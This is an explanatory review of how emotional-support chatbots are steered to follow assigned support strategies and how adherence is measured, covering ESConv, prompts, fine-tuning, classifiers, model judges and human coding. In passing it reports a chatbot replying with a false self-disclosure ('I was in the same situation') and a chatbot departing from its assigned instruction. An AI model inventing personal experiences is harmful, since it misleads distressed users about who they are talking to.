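# Steering Chatbots to Follow a Planned Support Strategy, and Measuring How Closely They Follow It

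## What a support strategy is, and what it means to follow one

Emotional support chatbots are meant to ease a person's distress through conversation. Most now run on large language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Developers often want some control over the kind of reply the model gives. For example, they may want it to ask a question at one moment and reflect the person's feeling without giving advice at another. Each named kind of reply is called a *strategy*. The person asking for help is the *seeker*, and whoever answers, human or chatbot, is the *supporter*.

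*Building Emotional Support Chatbots in the Era of LLMs* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a strategy called a reflective statement with a seeker who writes, "I'm feeling really overwhelmed with all the work I have to do," and a supporter who replies, "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed with your workload." The reply adds no information but is meant to show that the supporter listened. Under the strategy "clarification", the supporter might instead ask, "Which part of the work is weighing on you most?" Under "suggest options", the reply could be, "Could you ask your manager which of these deadlines can move?" All three replies are fluent and on topic, but they lead the conversation in different directions. If a developer asks for a reflective statement and the chatbot gives advice, it has not followed the strategy, even if the reply is pleasant.

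### Where the lists of strategies come from

Most lists of strategies go back to the psychologist Clara Hill, whose textbook teaches students basic helping skills. *Helping skills facilitating exploration, insight, and action* (Hill and O'Brien, 1999) sets out a three-stage model, which the fifth edition, *Helping skills* (Hill, 2020), keeps. The helper first draws out what the problem is (exploration), then helps the person reach a new understanding of themselves (insight) and decide what to do (action). Each stage has its own recommended skills.

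Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, adapted Hill's model for chatbots and built ESConv, the dataset that much of the later work uses. Their version is meant for ordinary conversation between friends or peers, not professional counselling. They replaced the insight stage with "comforting", because insight usually requires the helper to reinterpret someone's behaviour and feelings, which they judged difficult and risky for an inexperienced supporter. They also left out skills such as challenging, in which the helper points out irrational beliefs that the person has not noticed or does not want to change. The resulting list has seven strategies and a catch-all category.

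| Strategy in ESConv | What the supporter does | Share of supporter messages |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably in an open-ended way | 20.9% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Puts the seeker's statements more concisely | 5.9% |
| Reflection of feelings | Names and describes what the seeker feels | 7.8% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or emotion | 9.4% |
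| Affirmation and reassurance | Affirms strengths and encourages | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes a change without dictating it | 15.6% |
| Information | Offers facts, opinions or resources, or answers a question | 6.1% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries and anything else | 18.1% |

ESConv contains 1,053 English conversations, averaging 29.8 messages each. The supporters were crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Liu and colleagues gave applicants a tutorial with one exercise for each stage and each strategy, each ending in a quiz question. Of 5,449 applicants, 425 passed. Before the chat, seekers filled in a survey, naming their problem and rating the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 5. They rated the intensity again afterwards.

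Supporters in ESConv picked a strategy from the list before writing each message. Each label therefore records what the supporter intended to do, which the message may or may not achieve. Newly qualified supporters later reviewed 2,545 messages, about a sixth of the total. The research team then examined cases where more than three quarters of the reviewers disagreed with the label, and corrected 139 labels.

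Average emotional intensity fell from 4.04 before the conversations to 2.14 after. Some of this improvement is probably due to how Liu and colleagues selected conversations for the dataset, rather than to the supporters' help, because one of their criteria was a fall of at least one point.

ESConv's eight categories are coarse, and several groups have since refined them. *Before and After ChatGPT*, a 2026 review of emotional support systems, describes ESConv as insufficient to cover the full range of counselling strategies. *ESCoT* (2024) adds six more strategies from Hill's book, including summarising, assigning homework and "immediacy", which means talking about what is happening between helper and client. *IntentionESC* (Zhang, Wang and Jin, 2025) splits questions into those about thoughts, feelings and actions.

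The finer list that matters most here began with Zheng and colleagues, who drew on Hill and on a World Health Organization document to compile 16 strategies. Madani, Saha and Srihari (2024), in *Steering Conversational Large Language Models for Long Emotional Support Conversations*, adapted it to 15. They dropped "empathetic statements" and the catch-all, and added "chit chat", light conversation to build rapport. In their version:

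- *Emotional validation* means accepting the person's emotions as legitimate and important.
- *Normalize experiences* means helping the person see that what they feel is common and nothing to be ashamed of.
- *Reframe negative thoughts* means shifting an unhelpful thought toward a more positive or realistic one.
- *Collaborative planning* means working out, together with the person, how to tackle a specific problem.
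- *Provide different perspectives* means offering a new way to look at the situation.

The remaining strategies are affirmation, clarification, offering hope, promoting self-care, avoiding judgment and criticism, reflective statements, sharing information, stress management, suggesting options, and chit chat.

A longer list of strategies gives finer control, but the strategies are harder to tell apart. Zheng and colleagues illustrate "suggest options" by asking whether the user has considered deep breathing or mindfulness, while Madani and colleagues give almost the same question as an example of "stress management". "Avoid judgment and criticism" mostly describes what the supporter should leave out, and nearly any reply that is kind satisfies it. Some disagreement about whether a reply followed its strategy therefore comes from the list rather than from the chatbot's behavior.

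### The first steered systems

Liu and colleagues also trained the first chatbots on ESConv, using small versions of two dialogue models of the time, DialoGPT and BlenderBot. Language models process text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. The researchers invented a new token for each strategy and placed it in front of every supporter message in the training data. After training, the model produced a strategy token first and then a reply conditioned on it. If *x* is the conversation so far, *s* the strategy and *y* the reply, the model computes

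P(*s*, *y* | *x*) = P(*s* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *s*).

The first factor is the choice of strategy and the second is its execution. Because the two are separate, an experimenter can override the model's choice by replacing its strategy token with a different one, which is enough to count as steering in this literature.

The team compared three ways of filling the strategy slot. The "oracle" version received the strategy that the human supporter had picked at that point in the real conversation. The "joint" version predicted its own strategy, and a third version drew strategies at random in the proportions found in ESConv. The comparison also included a "vanilla" model trained on the same conversations without strategy tokens.

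BlenderBot wrote replies closer to the human's when it was given the strategy the human had used. Its score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences, rose from 15.43 for the vanilla model to 17.90. With predicted strategies, it scored 15.46, almost the same as the vanilla model. These scores are weak evidence about the quality of the replies, because a model given the human's strategy will naturally write something closer to the human's words, and a good reply that uses another strategy scores badly.

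The test with people is more informative. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chatted with two versions and said which they preferred, with 100 conversations for each pairing. Overall, they preferred predicted strategies to random ones by 56 to 36, with the rest tied. Both versions learned to execute strategies from the same data, so the gap comes mainly from when each strategy was used. Predicted strategies also beat the vanilla model overall, by 51 to 34, though this difference was significant only at the looser 0.1 threshold.

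Neither comparison tested whether the replies followed their strategy tokens. Liu and colleagues named "strategy-constrained response generation" as part of the task, but they measured user preference and similarity to human replies. Most later work tried to improve how strategies are chosen. Zhang and colleagues describe two systems, MultiESC, which plans strategies by anticipating the seeker's reaction, and MISC, which blends several strategies in one reply. Blending may well suit real conversation, but it makes it harder to define what counts as following an instruction.

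### Choosing well, carrying out and helping

*Appropriateness* is whether the assigned strategy suited the moment, *adherence* is whether the reply carried it out, and benefit is whether the seeker felt or coped better afterwards. Any one of these can hold without the others.

Zhang and colleagues describe a seeker who is distressed after just losing a job. They say a supporter should comfort this person first, and that quick advice may miss the person's emotional state or even backfire. If they are right about this seeker, each of the three replies in the table succeeds in exactly one respect. The advice in the second row is theirs, and the other replies and the outcomes are invented for illustration.

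| Assigned strategy | Reply | Suited the moment? | Carried out? | Helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | "Have you checked the job boards yet?" | Yes | No | No |
| Providing suggestions | "It's okay, you can start looking for another job right away." | No | Yes | No |
| Providing suggestions | "That's a huge blow. Anyone would be shaken by it." | No | No | Yes |

The last row is awkward for people building these systems because the chatbot disobeyed a bad instruction and the seeker was better off. An adherence score rightly counts this as a failure, because it measures how closely the chatbot follows the controller's instructions, regardless of whether they are good.

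Each question also requires different evidence. Someone can judge appropriateness from the conversation before the reply is written, although Madani and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct strategy to continue with. Judging adherence requires only the instruction and the reply, while judging benefit requires evidence from the seeker. Madani and colleagues state that they evaluate only adherence, because they assigned strategies at random, which made it pointless to ask which reply was more helpful.

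Following a strategy can even produce an undesirable reply. In one conversation that Liu and colleagues print, a seeker is worn out by a friend's drinking. The model selects self-disclosure and writes, "I was in the same situation." The reply fits the strategy perfectly, but it is false because the chatbot has never had a friend who drinks.

Psychotherapy researchers have studied the same distinction in human therapists, and their results are a reason not to treat adherence as a proxy for benefit. *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled results from 62 studies and found no significant association between how closely therapists kept to the prescribed methods and how well patients did. Competence, defined as knowledge, skill and appropriateness, had a small positive association with outcome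 (r = 0.17), but only in studies that did not account for several patients sharing a therapist. Measures of "integrity", a less settled concept that combines adherence with competence, correlated with outcome at 0.15 to 0.23.

A later study of 85 patients in two Stockholm clinics, *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It found large improvements, but these were not associated with either the therapists' adherence or their competence.

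These results do not apply directly to chatbots. In a clinic, adherence means delivering a treatment over weeks, and the trained therapists in Stockholm mostly did so. When everyone scores fairly high, a correlation between adherence and outcomes is hard to detect. A chatbot that ignores its instructions half the time would score much lower. Still, higher adherence does not necessarily help the seeker.

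Evidence on which moves help is thinner. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, found only ten studies that met their criteria, with 121 patients in total. Supportive and exploratory statements tended to be associated with better outcomes, and controlling and challenging statements with worse ones. One of the ten studies applied Hill's own coding system to six patients with depression. Questions, restatement, reflection and reassurance were associated with improvement, while challenge, interpretation, immediacy and self-disclosure were associated with worse outcomes. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' caution about insight, but not with their decision to keep self-disclosure. However, six patients are too few to settle much, and therapists may challenge patients more when they are already making little progress. Kadur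 and colleagues conclude that there is no unequivocal general answer to which statements help.

### Prompts, attention, fine-tuning and plans

Current systems mostly give the model its strategy in plain language. A chat model's input, or *prompt*, opens with a *system message* containing standing instructions. The conversation follows in order, with each turn marked as the user's or the assistant's, and the model writes the next assistant turn. In the standard layout that Madani and colleagues tested, the system message includes a summary of the seeker's situation and the strategy's name and definition. The words that name and define the strategy are called *strategy tokens*. This use of "token" is broader than the 2021 use, which referred to a single invented symbol.

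A weakness of this layout is that each exchange puts more text between the instruction at the top and the reply at the bottom. Madani and colleagues found that adherence falls as conversations get longer.

One suspected reason that chatbots drift from a strategy in long conversations is *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much it contributes to the next step of the calculation. Because the weights add up to one, the average weight falls as the conversation gets longer, which can leave less for the tokens that state the strategy.

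A developer can respond by rearranging the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour. This adjusts the model's internal numbers until replies like those in the examples become more probable. Madani and colleagues used LoRA, a variant that needs less computing power. It keeps the original numbers fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Their examples paired an instruction and a conversation with a reply written by another language model. A model trained this way learns to imitate how the other model carries out strategies such as reframing, including its mistakes.

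The discussion so far concerns single replies. A *plan* is a sequence of strategies or stages for a whole conversation. It may be fixed in advance, as in multi-stage therapy protocols, or worked out turn by turn. Exploration, comforting and action form a loose plan, and Liu and colleagues told their supporters to depart from that order when the conversation called for it. The supporters did vary their strategies. In ESConv, the most common run of three strategies (question, reassurance, question) makes up only about 2% of all such runs. A chatbot could carry out each strategy on request and still spend the whole session asking questions, and scoring its replies one at a time would not show that it should have moved on from exploring.

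## Judging from the text whether a reply follows its strategy

The most direct evidence of adherence is the text of the reply. A researcher who knows the assigned strategy can compare the reply's wording with a human supporter's, train a classifier to recognise strategies, or ask a person or another language model to judge the reply. These methods need neither a seeker nor access to the model's internals, so they are easy to run on thousands of replies. However, several can give a high score to a reply that does not follow the strategy.

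### Overlap with a human reply

Most earlier work on ESConv scored a reply by how closely it resembled a *reference*, the reply the human supporter gave at the same point in the conversation. BLEU depends on how many of the reply's runs of one to four words also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short replies. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its simplest form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the two texts.

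Suppose we instruct two chatbots to write a reflective statement, and the reference is the one from Zheng and colleagues, "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed with your workload." Both replies below are invented.

| Reply | Follows the strategy? | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "You've got far too much on your plate, and it's wearing you down." | Yes | 0.09 |
| "If you're feeling overwhelmed with your workload, try making a list." | No, it gives advice | 0.60 |

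The advice scores far higher because it repeats six consecutive words from the reference. Madani and colleagues reject scoring replies against a reference partly because one strategy allows many equally good replies. This objection holds even if the human supporter used the assigned strategy.

Reference replies can also be poor, yet a chatbot that copied them word for word would get a perfect overlap score. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and model replies to the same conversations, included the original ESConv replies as one of its 18 entries. Model judges preferred them in only 11% of comparisons, the lowest win rate of any entry.

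Some experimental evidence points the same way. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE-BENCH*, gave models a user's past chats and a distressing event, and asked them to infer the user's personality, pick a suitable strategy from a list of eight, and write a reply based on it. Fine-tuning brought the wording of one model, Qwen3-14B, closer to the reference replies, raising its BLEU score from 2.01 to 10.37, but the share of its replies with the intended strategy was 17.2% both before and after. This is only indirect evidence about adherence, because the models had to choose the strategy as well as carry it out. The two percentages are also not strictly comparable, since the researchers used the model's stated strategy before fine-tuning and a classifier's label afterwards.

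Overlap measures can rank the same model very differently. Of the six models that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned, Ministral-8B had the lowest BLEU score but the highest ROUGE-L score.

A more careful version compares meanings instead of words. In *Aligning with Lived Experience*, Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each reply into separate recommendations, then checked whether each one closely resembled a recommendation in the reference replies to up to ten similar posts. This method allows for many good answers and ignores differences in phrasing. It also worked fairly reliably, as two people who checked the splitting and grouping on 30 replies agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss support that consists of validation or personal disclosure. It therefore can't be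 used for much of the 15-strategy list, since reflective statements and affirmations don't contain recommendations.

### Guessing the strategy from the reply

Another approach dispenses with the reference. If a chatbot follows its instructions, a reader who sees only the reply should be able to guess which strategy the prompt contained. Madani and colleagues call this *predictability* and express it with Bayes' rule, where *S* is a strategy and *R* a reply:

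P(*S* | *R*) = P(*R* | *S*) × P(*S*) / P(*R*).

P(*S*) is the probability of strategy *S* before anyone reads the reply. P(*R* | *S*) is the probability that the model writes this reply when the prompt assigns that strategy, and P(*R*) is the probability that it writes this reply averaged over all strategies. The result, P(*S* | *R*), is the probability that the prompt assigned strategy *S*, given the reply.

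Suppose 15 strategies are equally likely before the reader sees the reply. If the reply is equally probable under all of them, each strategy's probability stays at 1/15, or about 0.067, and the reader learns nothing about which one was assigned. If the reply is ten times more likely under the assigned strategy than under each of the others, the assigned strategy's probability rises to 10/(10 + 14), or about 0.42. A reader who picks that strategy will still be wrong more often than right, because the other 14 have a combined probability of about 0.58.

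Madani and colleagues trained simple predictors to name the strategy from the reply and counted how often they were right, rather than calculating these probabilities directly. One predictor used two- and three-word phrases, and the other used a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The researchers trained the predictors separately on 21 collections of replies, one for each combination of three model sizes and seven prompt layouts, and tested them on replies they had held back.

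Training a separate predictor for each collection is seriously flawed because the predictor can guess the assigned strategy correctly even when the model never follows it. For example, a model might give suggestions whenever the prompt assigns a reflective statement, and reflect whenever the prompt assigns suggestions. A predictor trained on that model's replies would learn to label "Could you ask your manager?" a reflective statement, and would guess correctly every time.

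Madani and colleagues concede that predictability does not necessarily show adherence, and say it measures how well a model distinguishes between strategies. It is useful for that narrower purpose, because a model that comes to offer the same general sympathy whatever the instruction, as theirs did in long conversations, will have low predictability.

Overlap between strategies also lowers predictability. For example, "Have you tried deep breathing?" may be ten times more likely under "stress management" and "suggest options" than under each of the other 13 strategies. If the assigned strategy is one of those two, it gets a probability of only 10/33, or 0.30, even though the model followed the prompt.

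Another problem is that many of the phrases that best predicted each strategy for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model also appear in the example sentences that the prompt supplies with each definition. Madani and colleagues list the predictive phrases and find it reassuring that they suit the strategies. The predictor drops common words such as "in" and "you".

| Strategy | Predictive phrases | Example sentence in the prompt |
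|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | "shown incredible", "resilience facing" | "You've shown incredible resilience in facing these challenges." |
| Promote self-care | "setting aside time", "hobby enjoy" | "Have you considered setting aside some time for relaxation or a hobby you enjoy?" |
| Chit chat | "outdoor activities" | "Do you enjoy outdoor activities?" |

A model can therefore make its strategy easy to guess by copying the examples, whether or not they fit what the seeker has just said.

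### The strategy classifier

To score adherence automatically, Madani and colleagues trained one *strategy classifier* and applied it to every model's replies. They used RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often adapt to sort texts into categories. They trained it on replies from the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, each labelled with the strategy in its prompt. These are *weak labels* because nobody checked whether the replies followed their strategies.

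Using one classifier for all models largely removes the swapping problem. If a different model swaps reflections and suggestions, the classifier will mark both as wrong. This works only if the Llama-2 model that supplied the training replies usually followed its prompts. If it regularly carried out some strategy badly, the classifier learned the bad version as correct.

Madani and colleagues report that the classifier was right for 93.6% of 1,000 replies. They also break the result down by strategy. *Precision* is the share of replies given a label that actually fit it, and *recall* is the share of replies fitting a label that receive it. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

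| Strategy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Emotional validation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Stress management | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Reflective statements | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Clarification | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Avoid judgment and criticism | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The classifier's weakest result is for "avoid judgment and criticism", a strategy that nearly any kindly worded reply satisfies. Going by the published figures, it wrongly gave this label to about 19 replies, nearly a third of its 64 errors. It also missed nearly a fifth of the clarifications, which are hard to distinguish from reflective statements because the definition of clarification includes restating what the person said.

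The reported accuracy is less reliable than it looks because the checkers, who co-wrote the paper, saw the classifier's label with each reply and decided whether the reply used that strategy. This is easier than naming the strategy unaided, and it favours the classifier. Someone shown "Have you tried deep breathing?" with the label "stress management" would probably accept the label, but they would probably accept "suggest options" too.

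Confirming or rejecting a label is enough to calculate precision, but recall also requires knowing which strategy a reply used when the classifier got it wrong. Madani and colleagues also report recall figures, but do not say how they identified the correct strategy in those cases.

The choice of replies is a bigger problem. All 1,000 came from the two fine-tuned models, which were trained on the same synthetic replies as the classifier, so they closely resembled the classifier's training data. The classifier also produces the adherence scores for ordinary models, but nobody has measured its accuracy on their replies.

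In one published example, a seeker with an insecure job has just said they might try a new approach to finding work, and the assigned strategy is collaborative planning. The fine-tuned Llama-3 model writes, "let's work together to come up with a plan that feels comfortable for you", then asks what steps the seeker could take and suggests brainstorming strategies. Almost all of this wording comes from the three example sentences in the strategy's definition. The ordinary Llama-3 model offers to help with the seeker's application and cover letter. Both replies carry out the strategy, but only the fine-tuned model's consists almost entirely of stock phrases from the classifier's training data. If the classifier relies on such phrases, it will underrate ordinary models and exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning.

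*HEART* used a better check on a different classifier, a language model prompted with the same 15 strategies. Two people independently labelled 300 replies from humans and a range of models, then settled their disagreements. The classifier's average F1 against the agreed labels was 0.86, with a range of 0.78 to 0.93. It did well on reflective statements but worse on categories that are close to each other, such as stress management and suggesting options.

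The corresponding average for Madani and colleagues' classifier is about 0.94. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the *HEART* classifier can give a reply several labels or none. Still, the *HEART* figure of 0.86 is probably a better guide to how well software can recognise these strategies in varied text.

### Model judges and blind scoring

A *model judge* is a language model that scores or compares replies. Researchers can change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, without labelled training data. Madani and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and told it which strategy each reply was meant to follow. A judge given this information may find the strategy in a reply that barely contains it, much as a human checker may accept a label someone else proposed.

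Jiang and colleagues avoid this by giving their judge definitions of the eight strategies without saying which one the reply was supposed to use. The strategies are ways for a person to regulate emotion, such as acceptance, distraction or *reappraisal* (seeing a situation differently), rather than conversational moves like those in ESConv. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5 for "strategy realization".

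| Score | What the judge finds in the reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | No recognisable strategy, for example because the reply is generic or offers only empathy |
| 2 | Weak traces of one or more strategies, without a clear method for regulating emotion |
| 3 | A likely strategy in a basic or incomplete form, or blurred by other strategies |
| 4 | One dominant strategy that the judge can name with high confidence, with small gaps or mild blending |
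| 5 | One unmistakable strategy, with concrete guidance that uses the person's own situation |

Helpfulness, psychological appropriateness, naturalness and attention to the specific event each have their own score. This helps prevent a warm, fluent reply from being credited with a strategy it does not use.

The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 256 samples. The replies in Jiang and colleagues' dataset, which GPT-5-mini wrote using a prompt designed by experts, averaged above 4 across the five scores. The researchers say that the judge agreed strongly with a human expert but give no figure. The kappa of 0.84 they report is for a separate task, in which three annotators answered questions about the users' profiles.

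Blind scoring has a drawback, because the rubric measures only whether the reply makes *some* strategy clear. If the assigned strategy is acceptance and the reply is an excellent distraction exercise, it can still score 5. To measure adherence while keeping the scoring blind, researchers would also need the judge to name the strategy it recognised, so that they could compare it with the assigned one. The rubric would also need changes before it could be used with the 15-strategy list, because it gives the lowest score to pure empathy, which is what "emotional validation" requires.

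Asking a model which strategy its reply follows is a poor substitute for judging the text. In the main *VIBE-BENCH* experiments, models that had not been fine-tuned stated their strategy alongside the reply, and Jiang and colleagues scored the stated strategy. A model could name reappraisal as its strategy, write a distraction exercise and still get full credit.

### Trained human coders

Psychotherapy researchers have long measured whether therapists deliver a treatment as intended. They train people to code recorded sessions with a detailed manual, and the better-known manuals separate what the therapist did from how well they did it.

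Two of them are for *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. With the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC, unrelated to the chatbot system of that name), a coder labels each of the therapist's utterances as, for example, an open question, a reflection or a confrontation. Some labels count as consistent with the method and others as inconsistent. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is shorter and covers only the therapist. Coders count behaviours such as questions and reflections in a segment of about 20 minutes, and rate the whole segment from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and partnership.

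The MITI's counts come closer to measuring adherence, and its overall ratings come closer to measuring competence. A therapist who offers many reflections that miss the point can have high counts and a low rating for empathy. A strategy classifier resembles the counts, because it gives a clumsy reflection and a perceptive one the same label.

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale mainly measures competence, with 11 items scored from 0 to 6. Two of its items roughly separate appropriateness from adherence. For "strategy for change", raters judge how good the therapist's strategy was, regardless of how well the therapist carried it out. The item on applying cognitive-behavioural techniques covers how skilfully the therapist used them, whether or not they suited the problem. Raters disregard whether the patient changed when scoring either item.

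Trained coders still disagree, so researchers usually have at least two people code some of the same material. The percentage of matching answers can mislead when one answer is very common. *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for this:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

*D*ₒ is the disagreement between the raters, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement that would occur if the same ratings were assigned to the replies at random. Suppose two raters judge whether ten replies followed their strategies, and give the same answer for eight. If they agreed on four "yes" and four "no" answers, alpha is 0.62. If all eight shared answers were "yes", alpha is −0.06, slightly worse than chance, because nine in ten of the raters' answers were "yes" and they would have agreed on about eight replies by chance. On a graded scale, researchers can count large differences between scores more heavily than small ones.

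Madani and colleagues report an alpha of 0.91 for two raters who compared 150 pairs of replies on a scale from −4 to +4. That is very high, but the raters were co-authors of the paper and so shared an understanding of the strategies. They also rated which reply they preferred, taking coherence and naturalness into account, and did not have to name the strategy. Some pairs probably had an obvious winner, because the researchers chose prompt layouts that differed widely in how much of the model's attention went to the strategy.

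Agreement can be much lower when people have to assign labels. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (Star, Aquilina and Lin, 2026) used the Social Support Behavior Code, an established scheme for classifying supportive messages. A language model labelled chatbot replies, and two people independently labelled some of them as a check. The table gives their agreement as kappa.

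| Label | Model and first person | Model and second person |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Teaching | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Referral | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Validation | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The two people's agreement was only 0.16 for validation, which means that the reply affirms the person's perspective as reasonable. The model applied this label more often than either of them did, but they agreed too little to provide a firm standard for judging the model.

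This casts some doubt on the F1 of 0.98 that Madani and colleagues report for "emotional validation". The two categories are defined somewhat differently, and the fine-tuned models may have written validating replies that were unusually easy to spot. Checking existing labels may also have hidden real ambiguity.

The raters' expertise also matters. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared how well lay raters and experts spotted replies that endorsed the user's view of events. A majority vote among the lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that experts confirmed. Lay raters could therefore agree with one another and still miss the behaviour a study sets out to measure.

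### Replies that mix strategies

All of these methods are harder to apply when one reply contains several strategies, which is common. Star and colleagues allowed up to three labels per reply, and the shares they report for their main model add up to an average of about 2.4. Advice and validation each appeared in more than half of the replies.

A chatbot might write, "It sounds like this week has flattened you, and anyone in your place would feel the same. Could you ask your manager which deadlines can move?" This reply contains a reflective statement, an attempt to normalise the experience and a suggested option, but a classifier that returns one label has to discard two of them. If the assigned strategy was "suggest options" and the classifier returns "reflective statement", the reply counts as a failure, even though it contains the suggestion and the sympathy before it may be good practice.

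Madani and colleagues told the people checking their classifier to accept a label on a mixed reply only if the labelled strategy formed the "main argument". The rule is workable, but checkers must still decide whether two sentences of sympathy outweigh one of advice. In the workshop version of their work, they told raters comparing two replies to prefer the shorter one if both followed the strategy and both added other material. This penalises padding only when the replies are otherwise equal.

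Allowing several labels, as *HEART* does, preserves more of what the reply contains but makes adherence too easy to achieve. A chatbot that reflects, reassures, asks a question and gives advice in every message would pass whenever the prompt assigned any of those strategies, even if it ignored the instruction. A fair score would have to record what else the reply contained as well as whether it used the assigned strategy. One way to do this is to label each utterance separately, as MISC coders do. If the developer had asked for a reflective statement with no advice, a coder could mark the opening of the invented reply as correct and the question about deadlines as a departure from the instruction.

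## Which strategies models use when left to choose, compared with human helpers

Labelling replies by strategy also shows which strategies a chatbot uses when nobody assigns it one. These habits affect how easily it can be steered. A model that reassures people by default needs little help to follow the instruction "reassure", but one that rarely asks questions may need more than a line in its prompt to ask them. Most studies of these habits compare a model's choices with those of a human helper at the same point in a conversation. A difference is not necessarily a fault, because the human may not have chosen the best strategy.

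### Strategy preference bias

In *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024) first described language models' tendency to favour one or two strategies and called it *preference bias*. They gave models unfinished ESConv conversations and asked them to pick one of the eight strategies, then write a reply. The table shows how often each strategy came up in 4,833 samples, leaving out the catch-all category.

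| Strategy | Human supporters | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmation and reassurance | 17.9% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% |
| Question | 16.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.6% |
| Providing suggestions | 16.1% | 20.7% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Self-disclosure | 12.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Reflection of feelings | 12.0% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Information | 11.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
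| Restatement or paraphrasing | 7.4% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 8.0% |

GPT-4 chose reassurance more than three times as often as the human supporters did and almost never asked a question. Llama-2's choices were closer to the humans', but its prompt included two worked examples and the GPT models' prompts had none. Adding examples reduced ChatGPT's bias in a later test, so the examples may explain part of the difference.

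To measure the bias, Kang and colleagues borrowed the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each time the model and the human chose different strategies, the model's choice counts as beating the human's. Every strategy *i* then gets a preference score *p*ᵢ, fitted so that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ).

If a model reassured 30 times where the human had asked a question, and asked a question 10 times where the human had reassured, those results alone would make its preference for reassurance three times as high. Turns on which model and human agreed do not affect the scores. Kang and colleagues scale the scores to average 1 and define preference bias, *B*, as their standard deviation:

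*B* = √( Σ(*p*ᵢ − 1)² / *N* ),

where *N* is the number of strategies. With eight strategies, *B* can range from 0 to about 2.65, the value when a single strategy takes all the preference. ChatGPT scored 1.38 and Llama-2 70B scored 0.47.

A model can have a low *B* and still choose poorly, because a model that used each strategy exactly as often as the humans, but at random moments, would score about zero. Kang and colleagues therefore also report how often the models chose the same strategy as the human. GPT-4 did so 22.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random guessing. Many of the mismatches may have been reasonable choices, since several strategies can suit the same moment.

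Asking ChatGPT to revise its own reply made the bias worse, raising *B* from 1.38 to 1.60. A separate *strategy planner* worked much better. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama-2 model on ESConv to predict the next strategy, then had ChatGPT write a reply using that strategy. *B* fell to 0.36, and an F1 score for matching the human's choices rose from 13.5 to 21.1 out of 100. Llama-2 70B got exactly the same two scores with the planner, because the planner chose the strategy for both models and left their own preferences unchanged.

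A planner is useful only if the model carries out its choices. Kang and colleagues found that replies generally fitted the chosen strategy, but they give an example where the planner chose "information" and ChatGPT wrote something else. They suggest that ChatGPT may not have considered information appropriate at that point.

Crowdworkers also rated how satisfied the seeker would be with each reply, on a scale from 1 to 5. The share of replies scoring below 3 fell from 16.7% to 8.0% with the planner, and to 3.8% when ChatGPT received the strategy the human supporter had used. Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to lower bias, but the planner also matched the human's choices more often, so either change could be responsible. One of their results counts against a simple link between bias and quality. When ChatGPT revised its replies using its own feedback, bias (*B*) rose to 1.53,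 yet raters preferred the revised replies to the originals by 50.5% to 24.5%.

### Training models to choose more evenly

In *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the bias in the model itself. They suspected that a model overuses certain strategies partly because of gaps in what it learned before fine-tuning. To find these gaps, they sampled ten replies to each conversation and counted how many used the human helper's strategy. If none did, they classed the conversation as "unknown" to the model.

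They then fine-tuned the model and trained it further with *reinforcement learning*, which makes replies that earn a high reward more likely. The reward has two main parts. The first is *c*, the share of sampled replies that use the human's strategy. The second depends on *e*, the entropy of the strategies in the sample, which is 0 if all the replies use the same strategy and log 8 if they are spread evenly over all eight:

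- If at least one reply matches the human's strategy, the reward is *c* + 1 − *e*/log 8, which favours consistency.
- If none matches, the reward is *c* + *e*/log 8, which favours variety.

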